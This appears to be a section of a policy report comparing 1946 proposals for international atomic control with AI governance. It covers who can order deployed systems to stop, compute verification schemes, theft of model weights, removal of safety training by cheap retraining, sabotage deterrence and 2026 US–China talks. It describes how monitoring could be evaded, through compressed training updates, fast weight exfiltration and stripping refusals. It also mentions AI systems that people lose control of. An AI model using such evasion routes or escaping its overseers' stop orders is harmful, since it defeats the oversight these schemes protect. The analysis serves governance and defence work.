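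The differences between the technologies most weaken plans that copy the Atomic Development Authority (ADA). An AI equivalent that controlled large training runs would have much less control over the finished models, which, unlike plutonium, can be copied. The consultants' list of safe and dangerous activities also fits AI poorly, since one AI system can do both kinds of work.

The warnings from 1946 hold up much better because they concern governments and have little to do with physics. A country that is behind in AI would have the same reason as the Soviet Union to refuse to disclose first, and a leading country could misjudge its rival as badly as Groves did.

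The 1946 attempt at international control still justifies proposing something similarly bold for AI, but because it failed, it gives no reason to expect success.

### Authority over systems already built

The narrower agreements would affect how countries obtain and use AI, but they would not settle who can order a finished system to stop.

In the earlier example of the faulty chip-designing system, the engineers want to shut it down and the defence ministry wants it to keep working. Belfield leaves decisions about releasing models to national regulators. If the regulator sided with the ministry, the agency he proposes could declare that the country had broken the rules, and other members could stop selling chips to the country, but the system would keep running on the chips it already had.

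Under an agreement like the one on incidents at sea, the government might have to tell other countries about the fault but would not have to correct it. A rule like the one in the Outer Space Treaty would make the government responsible for any damage. This would give it a strong reason to want control over the company, but the rule would not specify which official should have that control. The patchwork that Klein and Patrick expect would not settle the matter either, because none of its organisations would have authority over the others.

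The NPT had the same gap, but it mattered less because a bomb does nothing until someone uses it, and the countries that had bombs had already decided who could give the order. An AI system may be working all day, and two bodies with plausible claims to authority can give it opposite instructions.

A narrow agreement could deal with part of this problem without common ownership. It could require each member to name one body with the legal power to stop any advanced system on its territory, and require developers to build systems that obey that body's order to stop. The United States might choose a commission and China a ministry. This would settle the dispute between the engineers and the defence ministry, but if the chosen body wanted to keep a dangerous system running, other countries could only protest, impose sanctions or threaten force.

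## Verification and the leader's readiness to share authority

Other countries can object to a dangerous AI system only if they know about it. The consultants of 1946 wanted to solve the same problem by putting uranium under international ownership, because nobody could build a bomb without it. Most proposals for AI focus instead on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Even if compute is suitable for this purpose, the leading country would still have to let its rivals check what it was doing.

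### Compute compared with uranium

In 2023 Mauricio Baker studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI treaties. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the checks nuclear inspectors had managed. A year later Girish Sastry and co-authors argued for governing AI through compute, because governments can detect and count large amounts of it, can deny it to people who break the rules, and have only a few suppliers to watch. Hatz places their work among the proposals that treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

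The comparison has to cover model weights as well as chips, because a thief can use a stolen model without the data centre that trained it.

| | Uranium and bomb material in 1946 | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rich deposits seemed rare. | Factories make more every year, and old chips lose their value. | Anyone with a copy can make another. |
| Detection | Separation plants were huge, but a mine in a closed country was hard to find. | The largest data centres use as much power as a city. A few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building. | A copy fits on a drive that one person can carry. |
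| Supply | A joint American and British trust claimed nearly all known output, but the Soviet Union found its own ore. | Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies. | Each developer holds its own. |
| Civilian use | There was very little. | Most use is civilian. | Most use is civilian. |
| Theft | The owner can weigh what is missing. | The owner can count what is missing. | Nothing is missing. |

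Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A site that large would be hard to hide from satellites. The compute for the very largest projects is easier to detect than a uranium mine was.

Civilian use is a much bigger problem for AI than it was for atomic energy. In 1946 no country had an atomic power industry, so the Acheson–Lilienthal report could treat every national uranium mine as a violation without closing anybody's business. Data centres already store medical records, stream films and answer customers' questions, so a treaty can't ban them all. A joint monopoly on very large data centres would make any such site outside it a clear violation, as with the mines, but it would require taking existing sites from the companies that own them.

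Physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling as programmers find more efficient methods. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader predicted that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, which would keep most discoveries out of reach of small groups. The 90 per cent figure is only that reader's estimate, and if the first reader is right, counting chips will eventually stop working as a method of verification.

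### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with a treaty, grouped by the cooperation they need. A country can use some of them, such as studying satellite pictures, on its own. Others require countries to admit inspectors, and the rest depend on agreements about AI chips.

Inspectors could start using the simplest methods immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure no chips are removed.

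A server at a known place could also help verify a chip's location. It could send a request that only a chip with a particular secret key can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's operator can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device.

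*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the AI Futures Project's proposal, reports the project's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the two countries could trace many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. New chips would be easier to track, because they could send auditors to the factories.

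The missing 1.5 per cent would still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies computing trends, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. On that basis, 1.5 per cent of the stock would have been the equivalent of about 330,000 H100s, or half of xAI's compute, although no single government would have held them all.

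Smuggling on this scale shows how far a country can get around controls that only its rival wants. It is not a fair test of a joint agreement, because China has no reason to help enforce American export controls.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. If better algorithms halved the required compute each year, the project could match those developers' earlier systems in about five years, or in about two and a half if the halving took six months. Plan A is meant to delay superintelligence for ten years, so it also tries to slow algorithmic progress. That is much harder to verify than a limit on compute, because a researcher can think of an improvement without a data centre.

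### Checking what the chips do

Even if inspectors found every chip, they would still need to know what the chips were computing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes among the things to verify the details of training runs, the use of safety tests and what a system does after its release, and counting chips would establish very little about these.

Belfield describes a way to check whether chips are in use without learning what they are doing. An auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with other work answers late. This is close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reveals only whether a country is cheating. But chips in a lawful data centre are usually busy, so the method mainly catches sites that falsely claim to be idle. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues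 that even knowing how much compute went into training would not be enough.

A treaty might let companies run existing models for customers but forbid them to train better ones. The same chips can do both. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous updates, whereas running it mostly sends out text. The AI Futures Project would therefore remove the fast network between racks of chips and limit the slower one. At ten megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send a single update to a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. Ordinary training needs many thousands of updates, so it would be too slow to be practical.

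A cheat could compress the updates and send them less often. Nobody has publicly tested how well this works for the largest models. Regularly wiping each rack's memory would help by destroying the hidden progress, but in an early test, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently missed some of its memory.

Inspectors could also record the traffic, in which the operator would claim that each answer came from an approved model, and recompute a random sample of the answers. If they check a fraction f of the answers, an operator who makes n false claims escapes detection with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. When inspectors check one answer in a thousand, an operator who makes 1,000 false claims has a 37 per cent chance of escaping, but one who makes 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Secretly training a large model would take far more than 5,000 false claims, so a small sample could be enough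 to detect it even in a very large data centre.

The difficulty is deciding who should own the computer that does the checking. Inspectors may see trade secrets and customers' conversations if they own it, but may not trust the answer if the operator does. Engineers could build a checking computer that sends out only 1,000 bits a second, so that copying a trillion weights would take about 250 years. But a valuable research idea might fit on one page, which would take less than a minute to send.

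Cost is a much smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Proving that no secret site exists is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, because one photograph can prove a violation but no number of clean inspections can rule one out elsewhere.

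Compute gives inspectors a better starting point than uranium did, but it leaves them with more work. They could find most large data centres quite soon, but can't yet reliably tell lawful use from secret training without learning things that companies and armies want to hide.

### Copied weights and warning time

The 1946 consultants thought a country that seized atomic plants would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could start running the model as soon as the weights reached suitable chips. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which an internet connection carrying ten billion bits a second could transfer in about thirteen minutes.

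Compute still limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. If each copy needed ten chips, a group with 1,000 chips could run 100 copies. A government that seized a whole data centre could run as many copies as the previous owner could. Chip controls therefore give some protection against a criminal group but very little against a great power that already has plenty of chips.

The owner of a stolen AI model may also be slow to notice the theft, because copying a model leaves the original in place. By contrast, a government that expelled the Atomic Development Authority's staff from a plutonium plant would have revealed its own violation. In 2024 Belfield cited RAND's five-level security scale and wrote that no AI company had reached the third level. A company at that level could probably stop criminal groups and its own dishonest employees, but not the best government spies. Companies may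 have improved in the two years since, but a multinational body would need the highest level from its first day.

Engineers could restore some warning time by limiting how fast data can leave a site. If all outgoing data had to pass through a link that carried one million bits a second, stealing a terabyte would take about three months. This limit might suit a research laboratory, but not a commercial data centre that serves millions of people.

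The AI Futures Project's limit on how fast each rack can send data out would not prevent theft either. If a thousand racks each sent a different part of the model at ten megabytes a second, all of it would be out in less than two minutes. Someone would have to check what data was leaving as well as how fast.

### Safeguards that training can remove

The consultants hoped that denaturing would let countries hold reactor fuel without being able to use it in bombs. AI developers hope for something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to obey only its proper principal.

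Reversing denaturing would have taken a separation plant and months or years of work, whereas a model's training can be reversed with only more training. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on ten trillion words and a thief retrained it on ten million, the thief would need about a millionth of the original computation.

Removing a model's trained safeguards requires its weights. Someone who uses the model through a company's website can only try to trick it, and the company can close the account. Trained safeguards are therefore useful while the developer keeps the weights. But denaturing was supposed to work after the fuel had left the Atomic Development Authority's control, and trained safeguards are weakest once the weights have left the developer's control. A treaty should not rely on them to make it safe to hand over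 a model.

Other methods may last longer. A developer could leave dangerous material, such as instructions for making a virus more infectious, out of the training text. Anyone who stole the model would then have to find the material and train the model on it. Chips could also keep the model's weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so that a stolen copy would be useless on other chips. This encryption is more like the coded locks on American bombs than like denaturing.

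But rivals would have to trust the lock. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex devices required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. China would have good reason to suspect that the United States could open a lock designed by an American company.

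### Tests that could settle the technical question

Much of this disagreement is about engineering, so experiments could settle that part before governments sign anything. IFP, an American research institute, wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and offer prizes for better methods. One team could run the site under treaty rules while another, with insiders' help, tried to train a model in secret or remove its weights. If skilled attackers kept failing, inspectors could rely on compute much as the consultants wanted to rely on uranium. If the attackers could train at a tenth of the normal speed, the treaty would need much lower limits on compute.

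A joint count of chips would be another useful test. The United States and China could exchange lists of their data centres and compare them with factory records and their own intelligence. The share of chips left unaccounted for would replace the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 per cent.

Neither test would show how quickly algorithms are improving. Developers would have to report each year, at least to governments, how much compute they need to reach the same result. If that amount halved each year, limits on compute would be useful for several years, but if it suddenly fell to a hundredth, most of them would be worthless.

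### A lead of months instead of years

The American atomic monopoly lasted just over four years, and the American lead in AI is probably much shorter. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated from public ratings that Chinese models were about three to six months behind American ones. Such ratings are usually based on which of two answers people prefer.

That estimate is old for such a fast-moving field, and American officials have been less exact since. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was leading by a lot. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China remained close enough to believe it could catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government broadcaster VOA. The gap in chips may be much wider. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury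 Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the Chinese are probably "many years behind" in building their own. China can be further behind in chips than in AI because its companies also use foreign chips, which they buy under licence, rent abroad or smuggle.

Governments can measure the gap between the leader in AI and its rivals better than Groves could measure the Soviet programme, since anyone can test a model on the day a company releases it. But a government or company may keep its best model secret, so the real lead may be much larger or smaller than public ratings show.

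A lead of a few months could also matter more than it seems. Suppose the leader builds a system that makes its research five times faster, and its rival needs six months to build the same system. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years without the system.

### When a leader would rather share

A short lead can make sharing authority more attractive, because the leader has less to give up and may soon have nothing to bargain with. It can also make racing more urgent, because even a brief pause might let the rival overtake.

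An example with invented numbers shows when each argument is right. Suppose that winning the race is worth 20 to a country, losing is worth −30, and an agreement that both countries keep is worth 10 to each. A leader that believes it will win with probability q can expect 50q − 30 from racing. If it shares authority, there is a probability h that its rival cheats and wins in secret, so sharing is worth 10 − 40h. The leader should share if h is below 1 − 1.25q.

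| Leader's chance of winning a race | Expected value of racing | Highest chance of cheating it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | None. It should race. |
| 70% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | −5 | 37.5% |

As its lead shrinks, the leader can accept a greater risk of cheating, which supports the case for sharing authority. But cheating also becomes easier, because a rival that is close behind needs only a small secret project to win. If the risk of cheating rises faster than the leader's tolerance for it, a shorter lead makes agreement less likely. Better verification would slow that rise, so progress on inspecting compute could make the leader more willing to agree.

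Work summarised by Hatz gives some support to the fear of a close race. Stafford and colleagues combined features of nuclear arms races and patent competitions, and found that races between closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. They also found that spending more on safety could increase the overall risk, because it encouraged countries to release less mature systems sooner.

A leader's readiness to share authority depends at least as much on its view of accidents as on its lead. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that a race ends in a disaster in which each country loses 50. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would then expect to gain only 2 from racing, and should share if the chance of cheating is below 20 per cent. The American government could therefore become more willing to share, even if its lead did not shrink, if it became convinced that neither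 country could control the winning system.

The rival's interest in a deal tends to move in the opposite direction from the leader's. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Plan A co-author conceded that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, while the United States would have more. There may be only a short period when both want one. In 1946 the Soviet Union was far behind and still refused, partly because Stalin expected to catch up. McGuire describes China today in similar terms.

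IFP recommends extending the American lead to give the country more time. In principle, a country two years ahead could pause for a year to make its systems safer. The atomic precedent is discouraging, because the United States had a four-year lead from 1945 to 1949 and kept building bombs throughout. *AI 2040* doesn't expect the winner of an AI race to slow down on its own either, or to have much of a lead. According to Friedman, it gives its own alternative, Plan A, a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and, if it did happen, about a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years.

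### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that no country could safely win such a race. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. As Hatz explains it, every great power could attack the infrastructure on which its rivals' AI depends. A country would not try to dominate the others through superintelligence, because it would expect them to sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. If this is right, a leader gives up much less by sharing authority, because its rivals would never have let it use its lead.

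The argument requires rivals to notice the attempt in time and be able to stop it. They can see a new data centre from space, but the decisive step might be a better algorithm inside a building that looks unchanged. Destroying one site achieves little if the owner has already copied the weights to another. If the gap is only a few months, spies would have to discover the project and leaders would have to agree on an attack quickly.

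Threats of retaliation weaken the idea further. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest that countries could protect their most important AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacked it. If rivals believed the threat, it would also protect a country that was trying to dominate them.

The United States never attacked the Soviet atomic programme in the late 1940s, although some of its generals wanted to. China's data centres are much easier to find than Soviet atomic plants were. But China has nuclear weapons, so an American president would have even more reason to hesitate before attacking them.

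The threat of sabotage has not stopped the race so far. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for super intelligence). The threat might still deter a final and obvious attempt to take control, although a government would probably try to disguise that attempt as ordinary research.

### Calls for restraint and talks with China

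In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from people in technology and politics. The White House called the talks a Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China called them an AI Dialogue. Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

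In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet taken place. Public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

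Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

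They had chosen one of the hardest subjects to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political difficulty in regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they could hardly observe every commander to check whether he had really considered a machine's recommendation.

The competition continued during these talks, as it had in 1946. The Commerce Department introduced new limits on China's use of data centres in other countries to access advanced chips. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out a multinational authority.

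On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the 2025 paper on sabotage, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He wanted researchers to depart from what he called the "default path". In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Such warnings matter because some come from people who would lose money by slowing down. But a developer can want everyone to slow down without wanting anyone else to control its systems. A general slowdown would also preserve countries' relative positions. Hatz cites a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals won't see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The Soviets made the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

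By late November, the United States had agreed to talk to China and perhaps to warn it of accidents, but not to share authority. Neither country's officials could inspect the other's data centres or order its systems to stop. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

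### What would show that a leader is willing

Presidents' statements are weak evidence that the United States is ready to share authority, since Truman spoke sincerely of giving up the bomb while ordering more bombs. Accepting inspections at even one of its own data centres, on the terms it wanted for China's, would be much stronger evidence. A binding limit on training that delayed an American model would be stronger still, because the United States would be giving something up while it was ahead.

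China would have to show the same willingness, for example by letting inspectors count the chips in a few large data centres, including some that hold smuggled chips. If it refused even after the United States had opened comparable sites and relaxed its export controls, the main obstacle would probably be Chinese secrecy. If China agreed and the United States then withdrew, the main obstacle would more likely be American reluctance.

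The timing of an American offer to share authority would show how the size of the American lead affects the offer. If American officials became more interested in sharing authority when Chinese models caught up, that would support the argument that a country with a short lead gives up less by sharing. If they responded by loosening safety rules and speeding up development, that would strengthen the argument that a short lead makes racing ahead seem more urgent.

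The incident channel could provide evidence sooner than any treaty. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. If an American company lost control of a system and Washington warned Beijing before anyone else had noticed, the United States would be giving a rival useful information about its own weakness for the sake of safety.
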